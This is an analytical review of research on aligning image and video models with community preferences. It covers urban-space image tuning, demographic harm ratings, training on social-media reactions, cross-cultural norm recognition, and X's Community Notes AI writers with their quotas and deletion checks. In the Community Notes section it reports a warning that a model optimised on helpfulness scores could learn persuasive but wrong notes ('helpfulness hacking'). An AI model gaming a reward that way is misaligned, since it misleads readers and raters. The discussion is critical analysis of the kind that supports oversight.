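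Asking about one criterion at a time narrows the question but doesn't fully answer it. For example, a square may look safer because of its lighting, its distance from traffic or the people in it. Mushkani reports that prompts about safety can lead an image generator to add police or security guards, which changes what safety means for groups that the police treat differently. Taking a majority vote then discards even the limited information that separate criteria provide.

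The example pictures suggest that the model sometimes learned the wrong attribute. The model tuned on all six criteria tended to produce clearer walkways and more seating but did not reliably add ramps, tactile paving or multilingual signs. When the researchers asked for a shopping mall with wide aisles and ramps, the version tuned only for accessibility added more stairs. Stairs may have often appeared in pictures that residents preferred for other reasons, but a single example isn't enough to show this.

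Annotators were instructed to judge the space and ignore any people or animals, but the training loss covers the whole picture, including them. If the preferred pictures happened to show fewer elderly people, the model could learn to leave elderly people out, even though nobody voted for that.

*Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) uses separate questions to reduce the ambiguity. Raters choose which of two pictures shows more diversity in race and gender, which better matches the caption, and which they prefer. They can answer "about equal" to the first two questions but must pick a picture for the third. The answers can show that someone prefers a picture despite finding it less diverse, but not what they liked about it. To isolate the effect of a ramp, a researcher could ask people to compare a picture with an edited copy in which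 only the ramp has changed.

### Who finds a generated image harmful?

Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, instead asked how harmful people find generated images. Their dataset from Google, DIVE, has enough raters to compare groups. The main analysis uses 31,980 responses from 637 people, divided about equally among 30 combinations of gender, age group and ethnicity. Each person rated about 50 of 1,000 prompt-image pairs, so 20 to 30 people with different backgrounds rated each pair.

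The 1,000 prompt-image pairs came from Adversarial Nibbler, a public contest to find innocent-looking prompts that produce harmful pictures. Of these, 450 concerned bias, 300 sexually explicit content and 250 violence. The researchers favoured pairs on which earlier raters, trained in safety policy, had disagreed. The new raters gave each pair two scores from 0 to 4, one for how harmful they found it and one for how harmful they thought others would find it. They could also answer "unsure" and add comments.

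| Group | Harmful to me | Harmful to others |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Women | 1.08 | 1.33 |
| Black | 1.20 | 1.35 |
| South Asian | 1.04 | 1.36 |
| East Asian | 0.91 | 1.24 |
| Latinx | 0.90 | 1.32 |
| White | 0.77 | 1.15 |

The average scores hardly differed by age. The gap between Black and White raters was 0.43 when they rated harm to themselves but only 0.20 when they rated harm to others. A survey that asks only whether an image is harmful leaves people to decide whether to answer for themselves or for others.

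Group averages are a poor guide to how any one rater scored an image. The probability that a woman would give a higher harm score than a man was only 0.55. Overall agreement was low, at 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, partly because the researchers had selected divisive images. Black raters aged 18 to 27 were the most cohesive of the age and ethnicity groups, but their agreement with each other was only 0.33, compared with 0.24 between them and everyone else.

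These modest differences can still change a safety decision. Developers often average the scores of three to five people, so Rastogi and colleagues simulated panels of five. Of the 450 bias pairs, panels of South Asian, Latinx or Black raters each tended to flag 24 to 28 (about 6%) that panels of all other raters judged safe. The policy raters and two automated classifiers also missed many of the bias problems that the diverse raters identified.

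The researchers did not use DIVE to tune an image generator, but they did try to steer a judge, a small vision-language model from the Gemma family, by describing a demographic group in the prompt. The average rank correlation between its scores and that group's ratings rose from 0.024 to about 0.23, and adding example ratings made little difference. However, the printed prompt with a demographic description also includes an explanation that 0 means safe and 4 means very unsafe, which the prompt without a description lacks. This explanation could account for much of the improvement. Including it in both prompts, or comparing the scores with those of the wrong group, would be a better test.

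DIVE's ratings are also ambiguous, because people judged each picture together with its prompt. A picture of several men in lab coats may seem harmless until someone reads the prompt "a group of typical scientists". Rastogi and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the prompt from that of the image.

The Montreal participants helped write the criteria they applied, whereas DIVE's raters used categories chosen by researchers. DIVE's groups are also not necessarily communities with shared norms. All the raters lived in the United States or the United Kingdom, and the "East Asian" group included people registered as Middle Eastern. The candidate images have a regional slant too, and raters can't flag a kind of harm that nobody submitted. *Going PLACES* (2026), which collected 26,139 harmful prompt-image pairs through four regional contests in the Global South, cites an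 estimate that 57% of Adversarial Nibbler's participants came from North America.

### What would carry over to a vision-language model

Developers could apply much of the Montreal method to a vision-language model. Residents could define the criteria in the same way, then compare two written descriptions of the same street on each criterion, with a neutral option. Developers could then train the model on these comparisons with ordinary DPO. They could also use the existing votes to train a vision-language model to predict which picture residents would prefer on each criterion. The weights of the tuned image generator would not help with either task.

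Both answers would describe the same street, so a difference in scenery could no longer explain the vote. The descriptions could still differ in accuracy, tone and what they mention. The model must also first interpret the street roughly as residents do. *Do Vision-Language Models See Urban Scenes as People Do?* (Mushkani, 2025) tested seven models on 100 Montreal street scenes, half of them synthetic, and compared their answers with those of 12 people from seven community groups. The models matched people better on visible properties than on subjective impressions. On questions that allowed several labels, the best model's overlap with people's answers was 0.48, where 1 means identical sets of labels.

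In *Benchmarks for Vision-Language Models in Urban Perception Should Be Reliability-Aware and Negotiated*, Mushkani (2026) uses the same set of scenes and finds that models' answers are closer to the human consensus on questions where people agree more with each other. A low score on a question that divides residents may therefore reflect their disagreement as well as the model's mistakes. He recommends publishing each model's score with the level of human agreement and how often people declined to answer.

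## Likes and comments as training data for images and video

The people who rated pictures in Montreal and for DIVE knew they were judging them, whereas most people who watch a video online leave at most a like or a comment. Singh, S I and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Human Behavior Improves Content Understanding Abilities of VLMs*, trained a vision-language model to predict those reactions, to see whether it would get better at interpreting images and video. They first posted the work in May 2024 as *LLaVA Finds Free Lunch* (2024), a title that refers to audiences supplying the reactions anyway, so that nobody has to pay annotators. The result is early and comes from a model that is small by current standards.

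### From seven million posts to 730,000 examples

The researchers' dataset, BLIFT, pairs pictures and videos with the reactions they drew. About 5 million items came from r/pics and r/videos, two general Reddit forums with more than 20 million members each. This is how many remained after each round of filtering:

| Reddit posts kept | Images | Videos |
|---|---|---|
| Posted from January 2018 onwards | 1.4 million | 1.1 million |
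| Not adult, deleted, duplicated or written by a bot | 876,000 | 983,000 |
| At least two comments, not counting very short or near-identical ones | 631,000 | 397,000 |
| Still available, and no longer than 500 seconds if a video | 400,000 | 80,000 |

For YouTube, the researchers took a list of well-known channels from Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia, and collected 2.2 million videos from 2018 to 2023. They dropped music, gaming, sports commentary, anime, memes, news and anything not in English, and kept only videos with more than 10,000 views. They then took the most-liked comments from each video and removed near-copies. That left 250,000 videos with about three comments each.

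The filtering helped, since a model trained on the unfiltered data improved less. But it also removed much of what distinguishes one audience from another. Fans of a game or band often share catchphrases, and the filtering discards both their videos and the comments that repeat each other.

### What the model sees and what it predicts

Singh and colleagues started from LLaMA-Vid, a 13-billion-parameter model that can process long videos. It compresses each frame into two tokens, the units a language model processes. One summarises the whole frame, and the other represents what is relevant to the user's question. The prompt also includes the video's title and an automatic transcript of the speech.

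From this, the model learns to write a text in two parts. The first describes each scene, in words that other models generated from the frames. The second gives the audience's reaction, meaning the percentage of viewers who liked the video and up to five popular comments. For a Gatorade advert with the gymnast Suni Lee, the correct text gives 2.0% likes and several comments calling her an inspiration. Training is ordinary fine-tuning, which minimises

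$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(z_t \mid v, m, z_{<t})$$

where $v$ is the video, $m$ is its title and transcript, $z_t$ is the $t$-th token of the correct text and $z_{<t}$ is everything before it. The loss falls as the model gives the correct text a higher probability.

An unpopular video is as useful for training as a popular one, because the model only has to predict that few people liked it. The formula doesn't treat a like as a reward and, unlike DPO, has no rejected response.

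The researchers trained Behavior-LLaVA on equal parts of these examples and LLaMA-Vid's original training data. Its perplexity on comments fell from 6.22 to 3.05, which is like choosing each next token from about three equally likely options instead of about six. Its predictions of likes and views reached an R² of 0.40 in the paper's tables but 0.45 in its text. An R² of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

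### The gains, and a control without the reactions

A model trained on 730,000 extra pictures and videos might improve even without the reactions. To check this, Singh and colleagues trained a control model, Ad-LLaVA, on the same items and scene descriptions but left out the likes and comments. The table gives each model's accuracy, in percent, without training on the tests' own examples. On the advert tests, all three models also received a GPT-3.5 summary of the advert.

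| Test | LLaMA-Vid | Control | Behavior-LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions in TV clips | 27.2 | 27.3 | 51.0 |
| Emotions in abstract paintings | 43.2 | 43.0 | 64.2 |
| Topic of an advert | 42.7 | 51.2 | 60.1 |
| Reason an advert gives viewers to act | 42.3 | 51.5 | 79.2 |
| Questions about actions in short videos | 58.9 | 59.0 | 59.2 |

The reactions helped most with emotions and persuasion and hardly at all with what people in a video are physically doing. This makes sense, because commenters tend to write about how a video made them feel and seldom describe what happens in it.

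Singh and colleagues' description of the control as performing much like the base model holds for emotions but not for adverts, where the control achieved about half of Behavior-LLaVA's gain on topics and a quarter of its gain on reasons. After further training on the advert test's own examples, the control scored 78.2 on reasons, compared with 81.7 for Behavior-LLaVA and 45.7 for the base model, LLaMA-Vid, so the extra videos and descriptions account for about 90% of that gain. Behavior-LLaVA's advantage over the base model on TV emotions also shrank after such training, from 24 points to less than four.

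The control may also have been at a disadvantage. Its printed prompt still asks for likes, comments and replay figures, although the correct text omits them. If the researchers used that prompt, they trained the control to leave questions unanswered.

Many of the paper's headline figures are relative improvements, which look large when the starting point is low. For example, the 300% gain on one test of video memorability is a rise from 0.03 to 0.12, while the corresponding figure for human consistency is 0.73. The researchers also chose the training mix using samples from six of the evaluation tasks, which could slightly inflate the results.

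A further experiment tested the signals separately. On the TV emotion test, this time after training on its examples, LLaMA-Vid scored 75.6. Adding only likes and views raised this to 76.2, adding only titles to 78.1 and adding only comments to 79.1. The full dataset gave 79.3. Titles helped more than likes and views, even though they come from whoever posted the video and aren't an audience reaction. Much of the benefit may therefore come from training on text that any person wrote about the video. Training another control on human-written descriptions, with the same amount of text as the comments, would show how much the audience's point of view adds.

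The comments also seem to have affected how the model writes. GPT-4V, acting as judge, scored the model's picture captions higher than LLaMA-Vid's for detail (8.1 against 7.6 out of 10) and quality (7.9 against 7.2), but slightly lower for correctness (7.3 against 7.4). One of the model's published captions reads more like advertising than description, calling Volkswagen "a timeless icon".

### Understanding content and adopting a community's norms

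These experiments test whether audience reactions help a model understand content, and the evidence that they do is fairly good for emotions. Singh and colleagues did not test the separate claim that reactions can steer a model towards one community's norms. They pooled reactions from two huge forums and thousands of channels, and chose the forums partly because their content had no particular theme. The prompt can include the channel's name, but no experiment checks whether the comments predicted for one channel suit its audience better than another's.

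Their results show that a model can be better at predicting an audience's reactions but worse at understanding content. A version trained on a 1:10 mix of data predicted reactions better than the final model, with a perplexity of 2.13 and an R² of 0.46. But its average improvement on six content tests was 5.5, compared with 12.6 for the final model.

A model that can predict a community's norms may not follow them in its own answers. It may correctly predict that a photography forum will criticise a blurred picture of a dog and that a pet forum will adore it, yet give both forums the same advice. To show steering, researchers would have to ask the model for advice on the picture and check whether its answer changed with the community. They could then repeat Kumar and colleagues' test of giving the model the wrong community's name.

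*VLM as Policy* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to steering. It used viewers' objections to train a vision-language model that decides which videos break the rules of Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform. The researchers collected videos with more than 30 reports, a dislike rate above 50%, or mostly negative comments. Experienced annotators then decided whether each video was a violation and of what kind. A larger model wrote the reasoning behind each decision, and a smaller one learned from these explanations through fine-tuning and DPO.

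In live tests on several parts of the platform, the system reduced the rate of user reports on videos by 20%. Here the reactions did change which content a model rates favorably, but only after annotators had applied categories from the company's guidelines. The model was also meant to reflect Kuaishou's users as a whole, so the result doesn't show that it could learn the different standards of two groups among them.

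### Social norms in American and Chinese television

A model can't be steered towards a norm in a video if it doesn't recognise the norm. In *VideoNorms*, Varimalla, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested recognition with 15-second clips from four American and four Chinese television shows. They matched the shows by genre and setting, pairing *The Office* with the Chinese workplace comedy *Amazing Night*, for example.

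In a pilot, annotators who wrote norms from scratch worked slowly and had a lot of room to disagree because so many norms were possible. The researchers therefore had Gemini 2.0 Pro draft the items. Each draft included a norm for the clip, such as shaking hands at a business introduction, a label for whether a character followed or broke it, verbal evidence from the dialogue, and nonverbal evidence such as a gesture or facial expression. Three annotators from the relevant country then checked and corrected every draft.

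| | American clips | Chinese clips |
|---|---|---|
| Drafted items | 511 | 500 |
| Share of fields edited, range across shows | 18–26% | 42–53% |
| "Followed" or "broken" label changed | 14% | 26% |
| All three annotators agreed | 54% | 14% |
| Items in the final benchmark | 273 | 269 |
| Final items in which the norm is followed | 64% | 83% |

Varimalla and colleagues take the higher editing rate as a warning against extracting norms automatically in cultures with less training data. The warning is sensible, but a different group of three annotators edited each set, so their habits could explain part of the difference. The Chinese annotators changed the description of the setting in 57% of cases and the Americans in 5%, and some of those changes may have been only to wording. All six annotators were graduates in their twenties who had each lived in only one country, so they are a narrow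 sample of either population.

The final benchmark contains items on which all three annotators agreed, plus items on which they split and two more annotators helped to settle the answer. Only about 71 of the 269 Chinese items were unanimous, so the annotators probably disagreed at first on roughly 200. The American half could be almost entirely unanimous. Some of the models' difficulty with the Chinese clips may therefore come from less certain reference answers.

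Seven open models then classified the character as following or breaking a given norm. The researchers scored them by macro F1, which averages performance on the two labels so that the rarer one counts equally. A model that always answered "followed" would score 38.9 on the American clips and 45.3 on the Chinese ones. LLaVA-Next-Video scored 39.0 and 45.3, so it almost certainly did the same. The best scores were 71.5 on the American clips and 64.9 on the Chinese ones, from two different models.

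When the character followed the norm, the odds of a correct answer were 57% higher for American clips than for Chinese ones, in a statistical model that accounted for differences between the video models and between items. A video model that answered correctly for 60% of these Chinese clips would do so for roughly 70% of the American ones. The researchers found no clear gap when the character broke the norm, but only about 46 Chinese items show a broken norm. Each of the eight shows also comes from a single country, so differences between the cultures are hard to separate from differences between the shows.

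The models were worse at giving nonverbal evidence than verbal evidence. GPT-5 rated both kinds from 1 to 5, counting only items that the tested model had labelled correctly. A score of 3 means the model noticed the relevant cue but didn't interpret it, and lower scores mean it missed the cue. Most nonverbal scores were between 2 and 2.7, so the models' main problem with gestures and faces was failing to notice them, a step that comes before interpreting their cultural meaning.

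The researchers also gave one model, InternVL-3.5, only part of each clip:

| Input | American clips | Chinese clips |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 69.4 | 42.5 |
| Video only | 55.6 | 61.5 |
| Both | 71.5 | 56.4 |

On the American clips, the transcript alone did nearly as well as the transcript and video together, while on the Chinese clips the video alone did best. Varimalla and colleagues suggest that the Chinese transcripts may be less accurate, or that Chinese speakers convey more without words. Human-made transcripts would help decide between these explanations. A 14-billion-parameter version of the model classified no better than the 8-billion-parameter one.

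VideoNorms could help test the steering claim. Researchers could train one model on reactions from American platforms and another on reactions from Chinese ones, then see whether each improved most on its own country's half of the dataset. They would need to be careful with comedy, because a viewer who likes a clip of a character breaking a norm for laughs is approving of the joke rather than the behaviour. Varimalla and colleagues included sitcoms partly because they contain such scenes.

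### Which part of the video people reacted to

A comment on a forum usually answers one short piece of text. A video contains many scenes, several speakers and a soundtrack, and a like applies to all of it at once. Singh and colleagues' example is a State Farm insurance advert with Arnold Schwarzenegger and Danny DeVito, which had 807,000 views, 4,300 likes and 352 comments. Its viewers were reacting to quite different things:

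| What the viewer wrote | What it concerns |
|---|---|
| The part with the sheep was hilarious | One scene |
| The ending, at 0:52, made me smile | One moment |
| Schwarzenegger can't pronounce a hard R | A speaker's voice |
| The two actors are a beautiful duet | The cast |
| It's sad that State Farm no longer covers the Bay Area | The company |

About 0.5% of views led to a like. As with a vote on a picture, the number of likes doesn't show what people liked.

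Some comments include a time, which solves the problem. YouTube's replay graph, which shows how often viewers return to each part of a video, gives the same kind of information without a written comment. In the State Farm advert, the most replayed moment was also 0:52. When Singh and colleagues added replay graphs to the training data, the model's score for finding a described moment in a video rose from 33.1 to 35.2, and its score for detecting highlights rose from 32.7 to 34.9. LLaMA-Vid had scored 30.3 and 32.4 on the same tasks.

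But replays measure attention, and people may replay a moment because it was funny, shocking or hard to hear. To learn what a community approves of, a developer would have to combine the graph with comments about the same few seconds. The developer would first have to match any comment that doesn't give a time, like the one about the sheep, to its scene.

People may also react to something the model doesn't receive. Behavior-LLaVA gets a transcript but no audio, so its input leaves out music, tone of voice and Schwarzenegger's accent. Comments in BLIFT discuss sound, including music choice and voice-overs. The model can only guess when it has to reproduce such a comment, and this could teach it to describe things that aren't in its input.

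Brief events can also fall between the sampled frames. *Engagement Prediction of Short Videos with Large Multimodal Models* (2025) reports that a model predicts engagement more accurately when it receives more frames per video. In the same experiments, calculating the engagement score from the model's internal features worked better than having the model write the score as text, as Behavior-LLaVA does for likes.

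### Who saw the video

Forum members can browse every thread, but on a video platform a recommendation system largely decides who sees a clip. Only those people can react to it, so the likes depend partly on the system's choices. This is exposure bias. If $s_g$ is the share of a clip's viewers who belong to group $g$, and $q_g$ is the share of those viewers who like it, then

$$\text{like rate} = \sum_g s_g\,q_g$$

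The platform largely controls $s_g$, and only $q_g$ depends on people's tastes. In this invented example, a recommender shows one clip mostly to fans of its subject and another mostly to other people.

| | Viewers who are fans | Fans who like it | Others who like it | Overall like rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip A | 90% | 5% | 1% | 4.6% |
| Clip B | 20% | 6% | 2% | 2.8% |

Both groups like clip B more, but clip A has the higher overall rate. A model trained on the totals would learn the wrong preference. If the developer knew each viewer's group and gave the groups equal weight, clip B would lead 4% to 3%. Public data such as BLIFT don't include viewers' groups. A platform could also show a small share of clips to randomly chosen users and learn only from their reactions.

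Comments have the same problem. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *HotComment* that a comment's popularity depends on the platform and audience as well as the wording. Their benchmark contains about 1.4 million pairs from three Chinese platforms, each matching a comment with its article or video. Popular comments must be among the 15 most liked and pass a minimum number of likes. Unpopular comments have ten likes or fewer and, to reduce the effect of timing, must have been posted on the same day as the article or video.

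Wu and colleagues train a separate popularity predictor for each platform. They also simulate an audience with language-model agents, one of which estimates how many viewers have a real interest in the subject and how many are casual. The simulation makes the assumptions about exposure explicit but can't confirm them, because it draws on public statistics about internet users, not records of who saw each comment.

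Exposure affects complaints as well. Kuaishou's dislike threshold is a percentage, which adjusts for how many people saw a video but not for who they were. If the recommender shows a harmless video to the wrong audience, the video may pass the threshold, but annotators can then clear it. A hateful video that reaches only people who enjoy it draws few dislikes or reports, so it may never enter the annotators' queue. Lu and colleagues also feed their model's judgements into Kuaishou's recommendations, so those judgements affect who sees later videos and can object to them.

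## Community Notes and its AI writers

Community Notes, a fact-checking system on the social network X, uses estimates of each rater's viewpoint to decide what the public sees, whereas Kuaishou counts dislikes without allowing for who gave them. Volunteers called contributors write short notes that correct a post or add context, usually with a link to a source. Other contributors rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note below the post only if people who usually disagree find it helpful, which is bridging on a very large scale. Language models now write many of the notes, and X's operator has trained one of them on what contributors found helpful in the past.

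*From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2025) describes the system's first four years. X launched it as Birdwatch in January 2021 and at first displayed whichever note had the most helpful ratings. Contributors tended to approve of notes from their own political side, so X switched to a bridging rule. New contributors can only rate notes until they earn the right to write them by giving ratings that match the notes' eventual outcomes. This rewards them for guessing the consensus as well as for judging the note.

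### The rule for showing a note

The core of the system is a formula that predicts each rating:

$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

Here $\hat{r}_{un}$ is the rating that the formula predicts rater $u$ will give note $n$, where helpful counts as 1, somewhat helpful as 0.5 and not helpful as 0. The global mean $\mu$ reflects how generous raters are overall, and the rater intercept $i_u$ is how much more or less generous rater $u$ is than average. The viewpoint factors $f_u$ and $f_n$ place the rater and the note on a line. Their product raises the prediction when both are on the same side of zero and lowers it when they are on opposite sides. The note intercept $i_n$ is how helpful people find the note after allowing for viewpoint, and X uses it as the note's score.

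A program chooses all the values together to bring the predictions as close as possible to the real ratings. The resulting line mostly follows left–right politics, even though nobody tells the system who is on the left or the right.

X's documentation has long given 0.40 as the basic threshold for the note intercept. The note's factor must also lie between −0.5 and 0.5, and in practice a note needs about ten ratings. The current system runs several versions of the formula, including some for particular topics and groups of users, and adds other checks, so an intercept above 0.40 doesn't guarantee that a note appears. Each note gets the status "Helpful", "Not Helpful" or "Needs More Ratings", and the public sees only the "Helpful" notes.

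In this invented example, $\mu$ is 0.2 and every rater intercept is 0. Left-leaning raters have a factor of −1 and right-leaning raters have a factor of +1.

| Note | Left raters who find it helpful | Right raters who find it helpful | Overall | Note intercept | Note factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided | 90 of 90 | 0 of 10 | 90% | 0.30 | −0.50 |
| Bridging | 35 of 50 | 35 of 50 | 70% | 0.50 | 0 |
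| Rated by one side only | 20 of 20 | No ratings | 100% | 0.13 | −0.67 |

The bridging note is the only one that passes, although a majority vote would rank it last. The one-sided note gets ratings of 1 from the left and 0 from the right. The formula fits the midpoint between the two groups with an intercept of 0.3, and the gap between them with the viewpoint factors. Another thousand ratings from the left would barely change the result.

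The last note fails because the program penalizes large values when it fits the formula. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) gives the penalty strengths as 0.15 for intercepts and 0.03 for factors. When all the approval comes from one side, the note could be good, which the intercept would capture, or it could suit that side, which the factor would capture. The factor is penalized less, so most of the approval goes into it.

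### A proposal to train on the score

The bridging rule makes X slow to show notes. Mohammadi and colleagues cite estimates that a note takes 15 hours on average to appear, by which time the post has reached about 80% of its audience. They also cite an estimate that X never shows a note on 91% of the posts for which at least one has been proposed. Writing notes takes effort, so one way to speed up the process is to have language models write them.

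*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) proposed that both people and models should write notes but that only people should rate them. The researchers argued that people's trust in the system depends more on who judges the notes than on who writes them. Three of the researchers worked on Community Notes at X.

They also proposed training the models on the ratings, a method they called reinforcement learning from community feedback. Developers first train a reward model to predict how different kinds of contributor would rate a draft. They then use these predictions to calculate the note intercept the draft would probably receive, and use that intercept as the reward when training the writer.

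Suppose left-leaning raters would give one draft 1.0 and right-leaning raters 0.2, while both groups would give a second draft 0.7. With the values in the example above, the expected intercepts are 0.4 and 0.5, so the second draft earns the higher reward. If developers trained on the plain average instead, and four in five raters were on the left, the first draft would score higher, at 0.84 to 0.70. The bridging reward therefore depends less on which side has more raters. It also trains the model toward a different target from that of Kumar and colleagues, whose training made answers suit one named subreddit at a time.

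Li and colleagues warned that a model that only maximises the score could settle on one bland style that offends nobody, so they suggested also rewarding notes that take a new approach. They also warned that too many AI notes could exhaust the raters or discourage human writers, and that the model might learn to write persuasive notes that are wrong, a problem they called "helpfulness hacking".

*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) also uses the name "reinforcement learning from community feedback", but for a different method. This method trains a model to predict which of two papers gets more citations, then rewards research ideas that the model ranks higher. It involves no bridging between groups.

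### How X admits and limits AI writers

X opened Community Notes to AI in September 2025 through its AI Note Writer API, which lets members of the public run programs that propose notes. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes the API and the largest program that uses it, the Community Writer. All six authors work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, which operates X, and they built the program they evaluate.

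A new program must first pass three checks on its latest 50 notes. At least 95% must have working links, and at least 98% must pass an abuse filter. For the third check, a small language model called ClaimOpinion scores each note on whether contributors are likely to think it addresses the post's claim without adding opinion. Of 65 accounts that began this process, 32 went on to publish notes for rating.

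After that, a program's daily quota depends on its hit rate:

$$\text{hit rate} = \frac{H - N}{H + N + U}$$

Here $H$, $N$ and $U$ are the numbers of the program's recent notes that are Helpful, Not Helpful and still undecided. A program with 15 Helpful notes, 5 Not Helpful and 80 undecided has a hit rate of 10% and may publish 50 notes a day. The limit rises to 200 at a hit rate of 15% and to the maximum of 500 at 20%. If at least eight of the program's last ten decided notes are Not Helpful, the limit drops to two a day.

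These rules are strict by human standards. Among human notes with enough ratings, 10.4% become Helpful and 9.0% Not Helpful, a net hit rate of 1.4%. An AI writer with that record could publish only about five notes a day. The hit rate over the last 14 days leaves out undecided notes with fewer than ten ratings, so an AI writer doesn't lose quota just because few people saw a post.

The community also influences which posts the programs see. X sorts posts into four lists by how strongly users have signalled that a post needs a note. The smallest list has about 430 posts a day, each with several requests for a note. The largest has about 24,000, and a single reply asking Grok, SpaceXAI's chatbot, whether a post is true can put it there. Programs earn access to the larger lists through good results. Posts reach the largest list sooner, at a median age of about three hours instead of ten, but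 far fewer of them need a note.

### Inside the Community Writer

The Community Writer first predicts which posts could get a Helpful note. Its post-selection model is a small neural network that uses the post's text, its author's record, its language, whether it has an image or video, and how quickly it is collecting views and replies. Miller and colleagues trained the model on earlier posts from the same lists, counting Helpful notes by any writer. The Community Writer also drops posts that too few people are likely to see, since notes on them would probably never collect ten ratings.

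Two models, Grok 4.20 and CN Grok, then research each remaining post on the web and on X, and either draft a note or decline. Grok 4.20 is a general model that receives detailed instructions. CN Grok has had extra training on Community Notes data and needs only a short prompt, which includes the sources that users most often suggested when they requested a note. Each model writes up to three drafts, and ClaimOpinion picks each model's best draft.

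CN Grok is the closest system yet to the 2025 proposal, but the paper says only that its training used "inputs about what people previously found helpful". It doesn't say whether the reward was a predicted note intercept or how much the training improved the notes. When drafts from both CN Grok and Grok 4.20 pass the filters, the program submits CN Grok's note. On a random 10% of posts, it may also submit Grok 4.20's note.

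The drafts have to pass three filters. The first is another specially trained Grok model that predicts whether contributors will find the note helpful. The second compares the draft with the program's 100 most recent Helpful notes and 100 recent failures, to avoid repeating a mistake. The third handles posts with images or video and works from screenshots of the post and the cited pages. If a note says a picture is out of context, for example, the source must contain exactly the same picture. For a video, the filter receives a series of still frames.

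The table follows posts from the smallest and largest lists through the process during June 2–29, 2026.

| | Smallest list | Largest list |
|---|---|---|
| Posts received | 11,995 | 682,889 |
| Left after post selection | 11,995 | 116,649 |
| Posts with a draft | 6,938 | 76,787 |
| Posts with a submitted note | 1,969 | 8,981 |
| Posts with a Helpful note | 206 | 946 |

The post-selection model is not used for the smallest list, and posts that already have a note from the program are removed before drafting. On the largest list, only 12% of posts with a draft ended up with a submitted note. On both lists, about one in ten posts with a submitted note got a Helpful one, so the selection and filtering make up for the lower quality of the larger list. But the largest list included 73.4% of the posts on which human writers earned a Helpful note, and post selection reduced this to 55.8%.

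Once a note is up for rating, a deletion model checks it every minute. From the third rating on, the model predicts whether the note will become Helpful, using the number of ratings of each kind from raters with negative, neutral and positive viewpoint factors, and the reasons they selected. The confidence required to delete a note is very high after three or four ratings and lower after five. A deleted note still counts towards the hit rate, so the program can't improve its quota by deleting notes that are likely to fail. The program can also revise an undecided note after one hour and again after three, but a filter blocks revisions that change too little.

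The deletion model saves contributors from rating notes that have little chance of success. It also gives the first few raters more influence over an AI note than over a human one, because X leaves a human note up after poor early ratings, and later ratings can still make it succeed.

### What it produced in June 2026

In those four weeks, the Community Writer wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of the notes that X showed, while using 22% of contributors' ratings. Its notes drew 55% of the views of shown notes. The figures leave out Collaborative Notes, a pilot feature that revises AI drafts using contributors' suggestions.

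These shares mean that a note from the Community Writer was about 1.6 times as likely to appear as the average note from all other writers. It also produced about 3.8 times as many Helpful notes per rating. This doesn't show that the program writes better than people, because it also chooses posts where a note has a good chance, filters out most of its drafts on the larger lists, and withdraws failing notes before they use many ratings. Most human writers do none of this systematically. Top writers, who make up 3.5% of active human writers, are a better comparison. Of the ratings on the Community Writer's notes, 29% went to notes that became Helpful, compared with 17% for top writers' notes, though withdrawing failing notes helps the program here too.

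Since the interface opened, the number of notes X shows each day has grown by 86%. Miller and colleagues cite this as evidence that AI notes add to human ones. The 86% comes from comparing two dates about a year apart, so anything else that changed on X in that time could have contributed to the growth.

They also find that on 42% of posts with a Helpful note, no person had proposed one, and that on 30% no AI had. They conclude that contributors saw the AI note, found it helpful and decided not to write their own. But contributors may instead never have noticed the post, or may write less now because an AI writer so often posts a note first. When both the Community Writer and someone else wrote a note that stayed up, the Community Writer was first 60% of the time. Li and colleagues had worried that AI would discourage human writers, which could also explain the 42%. X could test whether AI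 discourages them by keeping AI writers away from a random set of posts and counting how many human notes those posts attract.

### A field test outside the company

Li and Bakker ran their own AI writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. They work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, so the test was independent of X's staff, although both had written the 2025 proposal with three X employees. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026), first posted in April, compares 1,614 of the AI writer's notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts.

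Their program used Grok-4-fast for research and GPT-5-mini to decide whether to write a note and what to put in it. Neither model had special training on contributors' ratings, so the study measures what instructions and a ClaimOpinion check can achieve.

| | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Became Helpful | 13.07% | 18.02% |
| Became Not Helpful | 1.12% | 4.13% |
| Median number of ratings | 22 | 51 |
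| Average score from the same raters | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Helpful, using only the same raters | 2.40% | 1.89% |

In the raw figures, human notes were more likely to appear than AI notes. But AI writers could see a post only after enough users had flagged it, whereas people could write a note at any time. On posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came first. Earlier notes collect more ratings, and the penalty in X's formula pulls a note's score towards zero when it has few ratings.

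To control for this, Li and Bakker kept only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, then ran X's scoring program again. The AI notes now scored slightly but significantly higher than the human notes, though the share that became Helpful did not differ significantly. Only 32 to 40 of the 1,674 notes reached that status, because removing so many ratings left most notes with too few. So the AI notes' disadvantage disappears when the raters are the same, but there is no good evidence that X would have shown them more often than human notes.

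Raters who judged both an AI note and a human note on the same post saw little difference between them. They rated the two notes equally 71% of the time, preferred the AI note 15.8% of the time, and preferred the human note 13.2% of the time.

In their main analysis, Li and Bakker used all 108,169 ratings to estimate how the advantage of AI notes over human ones varied with the rater's viewpoint. Raters in the political centre scored AI notes about 0.10 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. The advantage was almost the same among left-leaning raters but only about 0.01 among right-leaning raters, which is probably indistinguishable from zero. The fitted formula implies that raters far enough to the right scored AI notes lower than human ones. The paper's summary, that AI notes did better across the political spectrum, is true of the simple averages for the three groups. But it leaves out how small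 the gain is among right-leaning raters, which matters because a note needs approval from both sides.

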